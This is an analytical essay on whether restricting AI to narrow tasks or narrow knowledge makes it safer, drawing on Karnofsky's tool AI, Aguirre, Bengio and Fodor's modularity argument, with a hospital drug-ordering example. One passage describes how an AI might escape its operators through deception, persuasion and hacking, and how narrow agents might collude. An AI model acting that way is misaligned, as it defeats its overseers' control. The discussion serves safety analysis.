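# Narrow AI as a Safety Strategy, and Whether Real Tasks Allow It

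## What narrow AI means and why it is proposed for safety

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one task or one restricted domain, such as playing chess or predicting protein shapes. General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody explicitly trained it for. Some researchers and at least one large technology company have proposed narrowness as a safety measure, reasoning that a system that does one sort of thing and knows little else has fewer ways to do harm. The proposal assumes that narrow systems can do the work people need. If doing a job well takes a general understanding of the world, a narrow system will do it badly, and the people who depend on the job will eventually buy a general-purpose one.

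Ordering drugs for a hospital takes more than bookkeeping. In an ordinary week, a program can count the stock of each drug, estimate next week's use from past weeks, and send an order when the count drops below a set level. But if the maker of a common antibiotic closes a factory, a good pharmacist reads the news, guesses that other hospitals will rush to buy the substitute, and orders early. The substitute comes in a different strength, so somebody has to warn the nurses, and it interacts badly with a blood thinner that many of the heart patients take. A hard flu season, a new surgeon with her own habits, or a refrigerator that fails over a holiday weekend may also change the right order, and no one could list every such event beforehand. The hospital can limit the program to routine orders and leave everything unusual to the pharmacist, but then the program doesn't help in the weeks when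 the pharmacist most wants help.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example of the same kind, a program that resolves calendar conflicts after each edit. The paper calls this job "seemingly simple", but a conflict often has no single solution, and attendees need timely notice of any change. The program may therefore negotiate over email, which fixed rules could not do, and it must then handle whatever colleagues write back.

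### The basic terms

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for new ones. He adds a second criterion, perhaps more useful for safety, that the scope and behaviour of narrow AI are predictable even when its results are not. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. The scope of general-purpose AI is uncertain. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, developed many abilities that its trainers did not predict or intend.

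Definitions of general-purpose AI mostly agree, but they differ on whether adaptability counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes systems that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under the second definition, a language model that a company has trained further to answer billing questions is still general-purpose, since someone else could adapt it again. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that a bespoke tool built on a general model can look narrow because of its packaging, while the underlying model keeps its open-ended range and its learned biases. They therefore base their classification on the model rather than the tool.

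A system trained on a narrow task can still have broad abilities. Developers train language models largely to predict words, so some people call the models narrow. Aguirre thinks this label is misleading because predicting text well requires many different abilities.

Four more terms recur in the debate. *Tool AI* informs or assists a person and pursues no goals of its own in the world. An *agent* chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. A *world model* is a representation that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. The bookkeeping program has a tiny world model, which predicts that if the hospital orders 200 vials on Monday, the shelf will hold 200 more on Thursday. The pharmacist's world model includes factories, rival hospitals and influenza. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into parts that different people or programs can do separately and then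 join through limited exchanges of information. For example, one program might forecast demand and another compare suppliers, sharing only a table of drug names and quantities.

### Narrow in what respect?

Writers on AI safety use "narrow" in three senses. A system can have a narrow task, narrow knowledge, or a narrow range of permitted actions. The range of permitted actions depends on the system's affordances, which are the actions, tools and access that its operators give it. A system can be narrow in one sense and broad in another. A police tool that only summarises witness statements has a narrow task, but if its developer builds it on a large language model, it has very broad knowledge, and the same model could draft emails or write code. An automatic bidder in an online auction has very little knowledge but spends money without human approval.

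The self-driving car shows how published work mixes up the senses of "narrow." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives it as an example of a narrow system and leaves it out of scope. Aguirre calls driving "nominally a narrow task" but holds that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to become reliable enough for public roads. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) presents the same car as a success for narrow training, because it does not have to learn from a broad body of text as a language model does. These descriptions can all be right. The task is narrow, but it requires broad knowledge of roads and the people near them, though not of unrelated subjects such as Roman history. The car's permitted actions include steering a heavy vehicle among pedestrians.

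Permitted actions are the easiest of the three to inspect, because a system's operators have to grant them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools that AI agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The study sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether they work in a constrained or an open setting. Searching Ticketmaster for tickets is perception in a constrained setting. Sending cryptocurrency is action in a constrained setting, and it somewhat widens what the agent can do. Operating a whole computer by mouse clicks is action in an open setting, and it widens what the agent can do a great deal. An operator could attach any of these tools to the same model without changing what the model knows.

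Even careful authors mix up these senses of "narrow". *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones by the scope of the tasks they support. But it classifies Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as general-purpose partly because the agent can edit files, run commands and reach the internet, which are affordances rather than tasks. The confusion is understandable because an agent usually needs more access to do more jobs, but the hospital could give a very knowledgeable assistant access to only a screen.

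### From Karnofsky's tools to Aguirre's three properties

That last arrangement is close to what Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 when explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to see a "Friendly" AI, a vastly superhuman system whose goals would fit with human ones. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching on such a system would end badly, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that this plan would allow no trial run.

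Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If the driver dislikes it, she changes the settings and looks at another. Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as short programs that differ in their last line. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the existing data *D*. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well, while the agent carries out *A*. Programmers can choose either ending wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky observed that they can do this in most or all modern software.

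He wanted a "tool-AGI", an artificial general intelligence that might understand more than any person but would only display its conclusions. His proposal restricted only the system's actions, so its knowledge did not have to be narrow.

One objection Karnofsky anticipated was that a tool must gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already acting in the world. He answered that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must plan what to learn and choose its answer from all possible responses. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to explain why ordinary software works without goals. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* renamed the idea a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", although Karnofsky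 had taken care to distinguish his tools from oracles, which are systems that only answer questions.

Ordinary readers raised a more practical worry, that people would turn tools into agents. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about this part of his post, one commenter predicted that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long" because agents offer speed and capability. A system administrator, commenting under the original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, said he did this at work. He would write a tool that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. Many thousands of tools are now available to AI agents, which suggests that his habit is common. Another commenter noted that a person who follows large, complicated plans without understanding them provides little protection,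 even if the machine takes no action itself. These comments don't refute Karnofsky, who claimed that tools are safer than agents, not that people would be content with tools, but they do mean that a restriction on permitted actions lasts only as long as someone wants to keep it.

Later work addressed breadth directly. The project page for *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, contrasts a translation system with a home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks, and asks whether the assistant's greater generality brings greater risk. It also asks whether people might safely trade generality against ability, with either general systems of limited ability or less general systems of high ability. Eric Drexler proposed replacing the single general machine with a collection of AI services.

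Aguirre put the idea of a trade-off in simple terms in 2025. He reads AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote, only humans combined all three to a high degree. He considers systems with just one the least worrying, such as an auction bidder (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go-playing program AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need serious effort to manage. He wants nobody to build a system with all three until people know how to control it, and the laws he proposes are strictest for developers who come close to building one.

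On this analysis, narrowness is one safeguard among several. A developer can leave a system general and capable but stop it from acting, as Karnofsky suggested, or let it act but keep it narrow. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more broadly than most, to cover both of these and some competent agents under close control. He acknowledges in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

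By the end of 2025, a version of the proposal had reached Microsoft. Suleyman (2025), the head of its AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that "domain specific superintelligences" would pose less severe problems of alignment (getting a system to do what people want) and containment (keeping it secure and under control). His main example is a Microsoft medical system that had solved 85% of the diagnostic case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which doctors reach about 20% at most. But the medical superintelligence Suleyman expects would cover the full range of diagnosis and also plan and predict in working clinics, which includes drug orders and many other tasks. Aguirre lists rather similar duties in a research hospital (diagnoses, treatment plans, clinical trials, staff schedules) to show what a *full* AGI could do, so a system limited to one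 domain can still have a very wide range of tasks.

### Why narrowness might make a system safer

The simplest reason is that a narrow system has fewer dangerous skills. A model that has learned no virology is little help to anyone who wants to make a virus, and Michaud and colleagues mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in this connection. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to loss of control. Programs that predict protein structures, play chess or detect cancer in medical images already outperform people at those tasks, but Bengio and colleagues judge them unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They recommend choosing a system's domain to exclude areas such as persuasion and hacking. Narrowing a system helps only when the dangerous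 skills lie outside its domain. Aguirre accepts that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive.

Narrow systems are also easier to test, and Relins and Birks give the fullest account of why. To build one, developers have to decide in advance what a right answer is and collect labelled examples of it. They can then count the errors, break the count down by ethnicity or age, and find out which inputs drove a particular prediction. If two police forces use systems for the same task, a finding about one is informative about the other. Building narrow systems is also slow and expensive, which keeps their number low enough that auditors may be able to keep up. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI can still be unsafe, and cite its record in criminal justice as proof. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* similarly argues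 that precise safety requirements are difficult to state for an agent with a general-purpose scope, but at least feasible for one that reschedules meetings.

How much of this benefit comes from narrow knowledge is less clear than Relins and Birks suggest. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which general-purpose models wrote code that passed automatic tests but was often unfit for use. A specialist coding model could have the same problem, because the tests don't cover everything the job requires. The hospital could check a general-purpose model's forecasts of antibiotic use against what the wards actually used, just as it would check a specialist's. But it could not easily check how the general-purpose model would respond to an input that nobody had thought of, and Relins and Birks have a stronger argument on that point.

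The remaining reason is that a collection of narrow tools might lower the risk of losing control, because, as Michaud and colleagues note, operating autonomously in the world requires a wide range of skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system trying to escape its operators would draw on deception or persuasion, combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and long-term planning. A system that lacks enough of these abilities should fail at some point. But the paper warns that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that a narrow agent might find a way to create a more capable version of itself. It concludes that the safest AI is not an agent, a view that also shapes Bengio's plan for a non-agentic system to screen the actions of agents.

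A developer who narrows only the system's task can therefore expect better tests but not much more. Removing dangerous skills would require narrowing what the system knows, which is harder.

### The argument in premises

Spread across these works is an argument with four premises:

1. People can split most valuable tasks into parts that exchange only limited information.
2. Each part needs only local knowledge, that is, knowledge of its own domain.
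3. A system with only local knowledge is safer than a system with general knowledge.
4. Joining the parts does not bring the danger back.

If all of these hold, people can have most of what they want from AI without building the systems that Aguirre fears. Karnofsky's proposal requires less. Because it restricts only what the system may do, it would still be viable even if nobody could split the important tasks and every one of them required general knowledge.

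Cognitive scientists have long debated whether tasks can be split. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that general reasoning, unlike perception, does not divide into modules (parts with specific functions), because any fact a person knows might bear on any conclusion. The frame problem, which began as a puzzle about how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged, raises a similar difficulty about how to find the relevant facts without checking all of them. In the hospital example, the forecasting program and the supplier program exchange a table of drugs and quantities, which has no column for the factory closure even though it affects the work of both. Engineers have also tested whether tasks can be split by trying to run large jobs through many specialised programs.

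Whether local knowledge is enough for each part is partly a mathematical question. Theorems about world models address how much an agent must have learned about its environment if it succeeds at goals with many steps. Training experiments, and comparisons of specialists with general-purpose systems on real work, provide more direct evidence. Published claims differ on which kind of system performs better. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent systems in any domain are general ones, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also from 2025, held that narrow systems can beat powerful generalists in their own domains. The first claim draws on examples from mathematics and coding, and the second on chess, proteins and medical images. It is not obvious which set of examples a hospital's drug orders resemble more.

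Researchers test whether narrow knowledge makes a system safer in practice by trimming models or filtering their training data. A developer gains little by removing a dangerous skill if someone else can easily restore it. Safety also depends on what a system can access. A program that knows little but has access to a hospital's bank details could do more damage than a more knowledgeable program without that access.

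The claim about joining the parts deserves more attention than it has had. Aguirre imagines composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, "in a strictly controllable way". This concedes that generality returns when the parts are combined, so safety depends entirely on control. Research on collusion between agents and on large collections of AI services tests whether that control is possible. The hospital has a smaller version of this problem, because somebody has to notice that the odd forecast, the missing supplier and the warning about blood thinners are all related to the same shortage. If the pharmacist has to notice, safety depends on how much time she has. If a program has to notice, it will need much of the general knowledge that the hospital split the task to avoid.

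## Fodor's argument that general reasoning cannot be split into modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that vision and understanding speech rely on specialised mechanisms that each use very little information, but that no such mechanism could fix beliefs in general. Fixing a belief means settling on what is probably true from evidence that falls short of proof, as a pharmacist does when she concludes that an odd forecast, a missing supplier and a drug warning all come from one shortage. Fodor was writing about the human mind. But if his reasons concern the task itself, they apply to anything that does the task, and a hospital could not hand the pharmacist's job to programs with narrow knowledge.

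### What Fodor meant by a module

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features that Fodor thought typical of modules. A module deals with a restricted subject matter. It runs whether or not the person wants it to, and it takes half a second or less. The person is conscious of its results but not of the steps that led to them. The results are "shallow", which roughly means that vision might deliver the concept of a dog or a chair but not of a proton. A module has its own fixed circuitry in the brain and breaks down in characteristic ways. For example, some brain injuries destroy the ability to recognise faces but leave most other abilities intact. A module also develops in children on a regular schedule. The remaining feature is informational encapsulation, which limits the information a module can use.

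Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features "to some interesting extent", but he treated encapsulation as close to essential, partly because it helps to explain the others. For example, a mechanism that can draw on only a little information runs quickly and needs little computation.

A mechanism is informationally encapsulated if, while it works, it can use only its inputs and whatever it keeps in its own store. One of Fodor's examples is the mechanism that works out the structure of a spoken sentence, which can use the sounds and the grammar of the language but nothing else the listener knows. Another example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. The line still looks longer after a viewer has measured both and is certain that they match. She remembers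 the measurement, but the part of her visual system that estimates length apparently cannot use it.

Domain specificity concerns which questions a mechanism answers, and encapsulation concerns what information it can use to answer them. People often confuse the two. Suppose a mechanism only recognises faces, but works faster when its owner has just heard that her brother is at the station. It is domain-specific but not encapsulated, because it uses what she heard about her brother. A program that checks lists of statements for contradictions is encapsulated but not domain-specific, because it accepts statements on any subject and uses only the list and the rules of logic. Domain specificity is roughly what writers on AI mean by a narrow task, and encapsulation is a strict form of narrow knowledge.

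### Whether perception is encapsulated

Some experiments cast doubt on encapsulation even in perception, where Fodor thought it strongest. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Fodor could accept this by treating speech perception as one module that takes in both sounds and lip movements. It is harder for him to explain why people who see one flash together with two beeps report two flashes, because nobody has a plausible candidate for a single specialised system that handles both flashes and beeps. In another experiment, a cough replaces the first sound of a word that ends in "eel". Listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, so the meaning of the sentence seems to affect what they hear.

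Whether beliefs and wishes can change what a person sees is more contested. Some psychologists have reported that desirable objects look closer, and that a target looks farther away to people who have thrown a heavy ball at it than to those who have thrown a light one. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argue that many of these effects concern judgement or attention rather than sight. In a follow-up to the ball study, experimenters told people to report only how far away the target looked, and the effect disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the case against encapsulated vision is weaker than its supporters claim.

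The Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures. Some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it, while adults in Western countries are especially susceptible. Years of childhood experience can apparently shape the visual system, but having measured the lines a minute ago does not change how they look. Trained machines may have a similar limitation, since an image classifier absorbs a great deal during training but cannot use news that appears afterward.

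Barrett and Kurzban describe something like encapsulation outside perception in *Modularity in Cognition*. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered people fudge shaped like feces. The participants knew it was fudge, but they were more reluctant to eat it than people who got the same fudge in another shape. Whatever produces disgust seems to respond to how something looks, regardless of what the person knows about it.

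On this evidence, perception is probably only partly encapsulated, and to varying degrees. Fodor's contrast between perception and general reasoning can still hold, because it requires only that much more of a person's knowledge influences what she concludes than what she sees.

### The argument about belief

Fodor called the parts of the mind that reason, plan and decide "central systems". His argument about them has six steps:

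1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot fix beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

Reasoning is *isotropic* if any known fact could turn out to be relevant to any conclusion. Fodor wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", provided that somebody can think of a connection. For example, in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Sun could have been shining, and his answer seemed too short for the slow evolution that Charles Darwin had described. A biologist who used only biological facts would have missed both the objection and its solution, which came from nuclear physics.

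Reasoning is *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, if the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Suppose one ward's records show twice the usual use of an antibiotic. An outbreak, a theft or a nurse's typing error could each explain the figure. The pharmacist prefers the typing error because it requires the fewest changes to her other beliefs about the ward, and she can't judge that by examining each explanation on its own.

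The two properties cause different problems for an encapsulated system. If reasoning is isotropic, a fact outside the system's store might always matter, whatever the designer has put in it. She can add that fact once she knows about it, but there will be others. If reasoning is Quinean, the system must also judge how well a hypothesis fits with a whole body of beliefs when it has access to only part of that body, and adding one more fact doesn't solve that problem.

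Carruthers's *Moderately massive modularity* quotes an everyday example from the philosophers Gregory Currie and Kim Sterelny. Max's confederate says that he took money out of their London bank today. Max remembers that today is a public holiday there, so he concludes that the bank was closed and the man is lying. The date of a holiday has nothing to do with honesty in general or with this man. A lie detector with complete information about voices, faces and motives, but none about holidays, would have missed the lie.

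Fodor was pessimistic about his own field because he thought that scientists understand a complex system by isolating simple parts that behave much the same on their own as they do within the system, and that central systems have no such parts. His "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science" was that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it".

### Science and everyday thought

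Fodor supported the second step mainly by analogy with science. He reasoned that scientists confirm theories isotropically, meaning that relevant evidence can come from any field, and that people form ordinary beliefs in a similar way. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that science is a poor model for how one person thinks. Scientists exchange letters, criticise each other and work in teams. They rely on written records and diagrams, and may take decades to connect two distant ideas. An ordinary thinker has seconds or minutes and often no paper. Many people working over many years can bring solar physics to bear on biology without any of them surveying everything they know.

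Some psychologists also doubted that their own beliefs were so coherent. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on Fodor's book, John Morton wrote that Fodor had a faith in the integrity of his own belief system that Morton could not have in his own.

These are good objections to the claim that people *routinely* weigh everything they know, but Fodor's conclusion requires only a weaker claim. Max can remember the holiday without a laboratory or colleagues, and a system that could never use such a fact would reason worse than he does. The encyclopedia similarly says that central processes are hard to describe as anything but relatively global, even if they are less global than science.

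Carruthers has a separate reply to the bank example. He thinks that people have a module for "mind-reading", or working out what others believe and want. On his account, this module contains the information that people generally remember whether they have just been to the bank. It therefore only has to query the rest of the mind about whether the man withdrew the money. Another system returns the answer that he did not, because the banks were closed. The mind-reading module uses this answer to infer that he is lying, without needing any information about holidays.

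This is a good description of how a narrow part can contribute to a broad judgement. But some other system still had to think of the holiday, and Carruthers accepts that many kinds of information could bear on what the man actually did. He also accepts that something must pass the questions around. That might be a general executive, which would not be modular, or a set of simple rules about what is salient. The exchange therefore makes mind-reading look more modular, but not detective work as a whole.

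Human psychology matters less to people who want to automate a job than it did to Fodor and Carruthers. A hospital needs the right order, however the system arrives at it. The closure of an antibiotic factory affects what the right order is whether or not a typical pharmacist would have thought of it, so the range of relevant facts can be open-ended even if human thinking is not.

### Cosmides and Tooby's case for specialised mechanisms

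Evolutionary psychologists came to a very different view, the *massive modularity hypothesis*, which holds that the mind consists largely or entirely of specialised mechanisms, including the parts that reason and decide. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who did most to develop it, compared the mind to a "confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". These might include one for recognising faces, one for detecting cheats and one for avoiding poisonous plants.

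Their main reason, given in *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994), is that a mechanism with only one job can do it better: "A jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none." An engineer can make such a mechanism fast and reliable because she doesn't need to compromise between jobs. Our ancestors had to find food, choose mates, raise children and escape predators, so natural selection should have given them a separate mechanism for each.

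They also argued that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived at all, for three reasons. What counts as a mistake differs from one domain to another, so no general measure of success exists from which a general learner could learn. Nor can an individual observe some of the facts that matter. For example, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when

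*C* < *rB*,

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Nobody can discover this rule by looking at a brother, because its effects emerge only over many generations. Finally, a general mechanism with no specialised knowledge would have to consider every possible action, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially as problems become more complex.

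Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, accepts all this for the sake of argument but thinks it shows at most that the mind must contain specialised *knowledge*, not that it has a specialised mechanism to process each kind. In what he calls the library model, a general reasoner consults separate bodies of knowledge about physical objects, living things, other people's minds and so on, some of them inborn. The reasoner could have one book on Hamilton's rule and another on what counts as a mistake in choosing a mate, and could use both to rule out most actions without considering them one by one.

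Cosmides and Tooby's argument about jacks of all trades fails against this model, because the librarian doesn't treat every problem the same way. They were thinking of a general mechanism that uses only what is true in every conceivable situation, and Samuels agrees that such a mechanism would be hopeless. But a mechanism can work on all kinds of problems and still use specific knowledge to solve them.

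It is hard to find evidence that would decide between the two models. To test whether someone understands false beliefs, psychologists tell a story in which Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne then moves it. The participant must say where Sally will look. Normal four-year-olds usually get this right. Autistic adolescents and adults often have difficulty with it even if their general intelligence is in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome, a developmental condition, usually pass despite average IQs in the 50s and 60s. Either a module for understanding minds or a *body of knowledge* about minds would explain the difference, if it were damaged in autistic people and spared in people with Williams syndrome. Helen Tager-Flusberg later found that people with Williams syndrome fail more advanced tasks about other minds, but Samuels shows that both models can explain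 this too.

Samuels's objection seems to me to refute the inference from specialised knowledge to specialised mechanisms, though the mind could still be massively modular for some other reason.

### Tractability and a weaker kind of encapsulation

Defenders of modularity also offer a computational argument, which Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, calls the only one that supports massive modularity as such. He assumes that the mind works by computation and that its computations must be *tractable*, meaning that a brain can finish them with the time and resources it has. A process that had to consult everything a person believes would never finish. So he concludes that mental processes must be encapsulated and that the mind must consist largely of modules.

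An example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak shows how quickly such a process becomes impractical. Suppose someone checks whether a new belief is consistent with her old ones by drawing up a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. The table has four lines for two beliefs, 1,024 for ten, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> for *n*. Carruthers (2008), in *Las heurísticas simples se encuentran con la modularidad masiva*, recounts that the table for only 138 beliefs is so long that a checker who took no more time per line than light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years.

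Carruthers knows that people combine information from distant subjects, so he doesn't claim that every module is encapsulated in Fodor's sense. He distinguishes two kinds of encapsulation. A system with *narrow-scope* encapsulation, Fodor's kind, cannot use any information from outside its own store while it works. A system with *wide-scope* encapsulation can use some outside information but not all of it. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, adds that nobody can list the facts such a system cannot use. Most of what the person knows plays no part on a given occasion because the system follows simple search rules and stops early.

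Some of these rules are very simple. For example, a person who is asked which of two German cities is larger, and has heard of only one, can choose that one. Psychologists have found that this rule does remarkably well, even compared with elaborate statistical methods. It uses one fact, and which fact depends on the question.

This change lets Carruthers avoid Fodor's argument, because a module that can consult outside facts can in principle be isotropic. The encyclopedia objects that this reply works partly by redefining encapsulation, since a system with wide-scope encapsulation is unencapsulated in Fodor's sense. Carruthers can still claim that the mind has many parts with distinct functions. But Fodor never denied that a mind could have parts of some kind, and his conclusion that central systems are not modules in his sense stands.

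In a 2005 paper, Samuels raised a more damaging objection, arguing that tractability doesn't require even wide-scope encapsulation. A system can have access to everything as long as it doesn't read everything. A person in a large library can take any book from the shelves, but she can answer her question in an afternoon by using the catalogue and opening three books. Villena reports that Samuels accepted modules as an important way to make thinking tractable but denied that they are the only plausible one.

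Encapsulation doesn't guarantee tractability either, as the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson has argued. Cherniak's example can be turned against Carruthers, because a module with a private store of just 138 beliefs would be thoroughly encapsulated but would never finish checking them with a truth table. To be tractable, a process needs a good method for deciding what to look at and when to stop. Finding that method is part of the frame problem, and Samuels's library needs one too, in the form of a good catalogue.

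Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that massive modularity makes thinking tractable by shifting part of the problem onto evolution, which then has to find a suitable set of modules. An engineer who plans to build a mind from specialists would face the same search.

### Getting the modules to work together

A mind made of modules still has to get each problem to the right module. Fodor argued in 2000 that this requires a general mechanism, because whatever sorts the problems must be able to recognise all of them. Barrett replied by comparing modules to enzymes. Enzymes share a common pool of molecules, and each binds only to the molecules that fit it, so nothing has to direct molecules to the right enzyme. Mental modules could likewise share a workspace, with each responding only to information that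 meets its requirements.

This works when each problem has a feature that identifies its type. It works less well for the bank holiday, which looks like a fact about calendars until someone sees that it is relevant to a lie.

A modular mind also has to combine results from different domains into one thought, and Carruthers suggests that it does this through language. If one module's output is that a toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left, and another's is that the toy is by the blue wall, the language system can join the two outputs into a single sentence. The person can then say the sentence silently to herself, and every module can process it. Over several rounds, modules that each handle one domain might together produce a thought that none of them could produce alone.

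Carruthers's account is plausible, although critics doubt that language can do so much. If it is correct, it undermines one premise of the case for narrow AI, that joining the parts does not bring the danger back. Carruthers is describing the human mind, which can study virology, deceive colleagues and make long-term plans. If that mind is massively modular, then specialist modules with a common language can make up a general intelligence. A safety plan that relies on keeping each part narrow would also have to restrict the information that the parts exchange.

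### What follows for machines

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides meant different things by "module". Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its specialised function, and they point out that such a system can have access to an enormous amount of information, as an internet search engine does. The hospital's ordering program could be specialised in the same way. It would only order drugs, but it would read the news, the surgeons' calendars and the flu statistics, and its knowledge might be broader than the pharmacist's. So even excellent evidence that the mind is full of specialised modules would not show that such modules can work with little knowledge.

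A specialised program doesn't need a specialised machine either. Samuels observed that he was writing his paper on a general-purpose computer, which could also run Tetris. A modern AI product can have the same structure, with a narrow program that runs on a general model. Relins and Birks worried about this structure in policing.

The difference between the two kinds of encapsulation matters for safety. A developer who wants to keep virology away from a system needs Fodor's strict kind, in which the system cannot use facts outside its store, whatever it is working on. Wide-scope encapsulation limits only what the system uses on one occasion. A system that reads only ten pages for each question, but can choose them from any library, could read ten pages about viruses. Since an efficient system needs at most this weaker kind, pursuing efficiency alone will not lead engineers to build systems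 with safely restricted knowledge. They would have to impose the restriction deliberately and accept any resulting loss in performance.

Facts about human minds also don't determine what engineers can build. Carruthers wrote in the early 2000s that just about everyone in artificial intelligence assumed some form of modularity. He thought networks that spread their knowledge over many connections had succeeded mainly at recognising patterns and could not, for principled reasons, explain structured thought. Large language models are networks of broadly this kind, and they write working programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Their designers didn't give them separate modules for physics and psychology, and their skills are often entangled.

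Fodor's pessimism about computers has also held up poorly, although he limited it to the kinds of model that cognitive scientists used at the time. A language model can apply botany to a question in astronomy when asked, and sometimes unprompted. But it is not encapsulated by subject, so its success is no evidence against his claim that encapsulated systems cannot reason this way. If anything, he would have expected a machine that can reason this way not to be encapsulated.

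Fodor's argument still allows for narrow systems in jobs that don't require open-ended belief fixation. Finding a tumour in a scan may be one such job. Reordering a drug may be another in an ordinary week, when the relevant facts are few and the hospital knows in advance what they are. But a factory closure, a new surgeon or a broken refrigerator can make other facts relevant, and a program that has only last month's stock figures cannot detect that the week is no longer ordinary.

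## The frame problem and the open-ended relevance of facts

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to write down in formal logic what a person must know to carry out a simple plan. They found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, they could not prove that a man still has a telephone after looking up a number unless they added that as an assumption. This was the original frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how a thinker finds the facts that matter to a decision without checking every fact it has. The wider problem matters for narrow AI because a designer who wants to restrict what a system knows must first work out what could matter to its task.

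### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object a colour makes it that colour, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose that object *A* is red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that *A* is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can close the gap by adding two more rules, called frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting an object doesn't change its position.

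Two extra rules are easy to write, but the number grows quickly. With 10 actions and 20 properties, there are 200 action-property pairs. If each action changes exactly one property, 10 of those pairs describe changes, and the programmer must write a rule for each of the other 190 saying that the action leaves the property unchanged. With 20 actions and 40 properties, she must write 780 such rules.

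The usual remedy is a default rule, called the common sense law of inertia, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This one rule replaces the 190. Classical logic cannot express it, because in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and the default has exceptions that nobody can list beforehand. If someone moves *A* into a pot of paint, the system has to give up the conclusion that *A* keeps its colour. Researchers therefore developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

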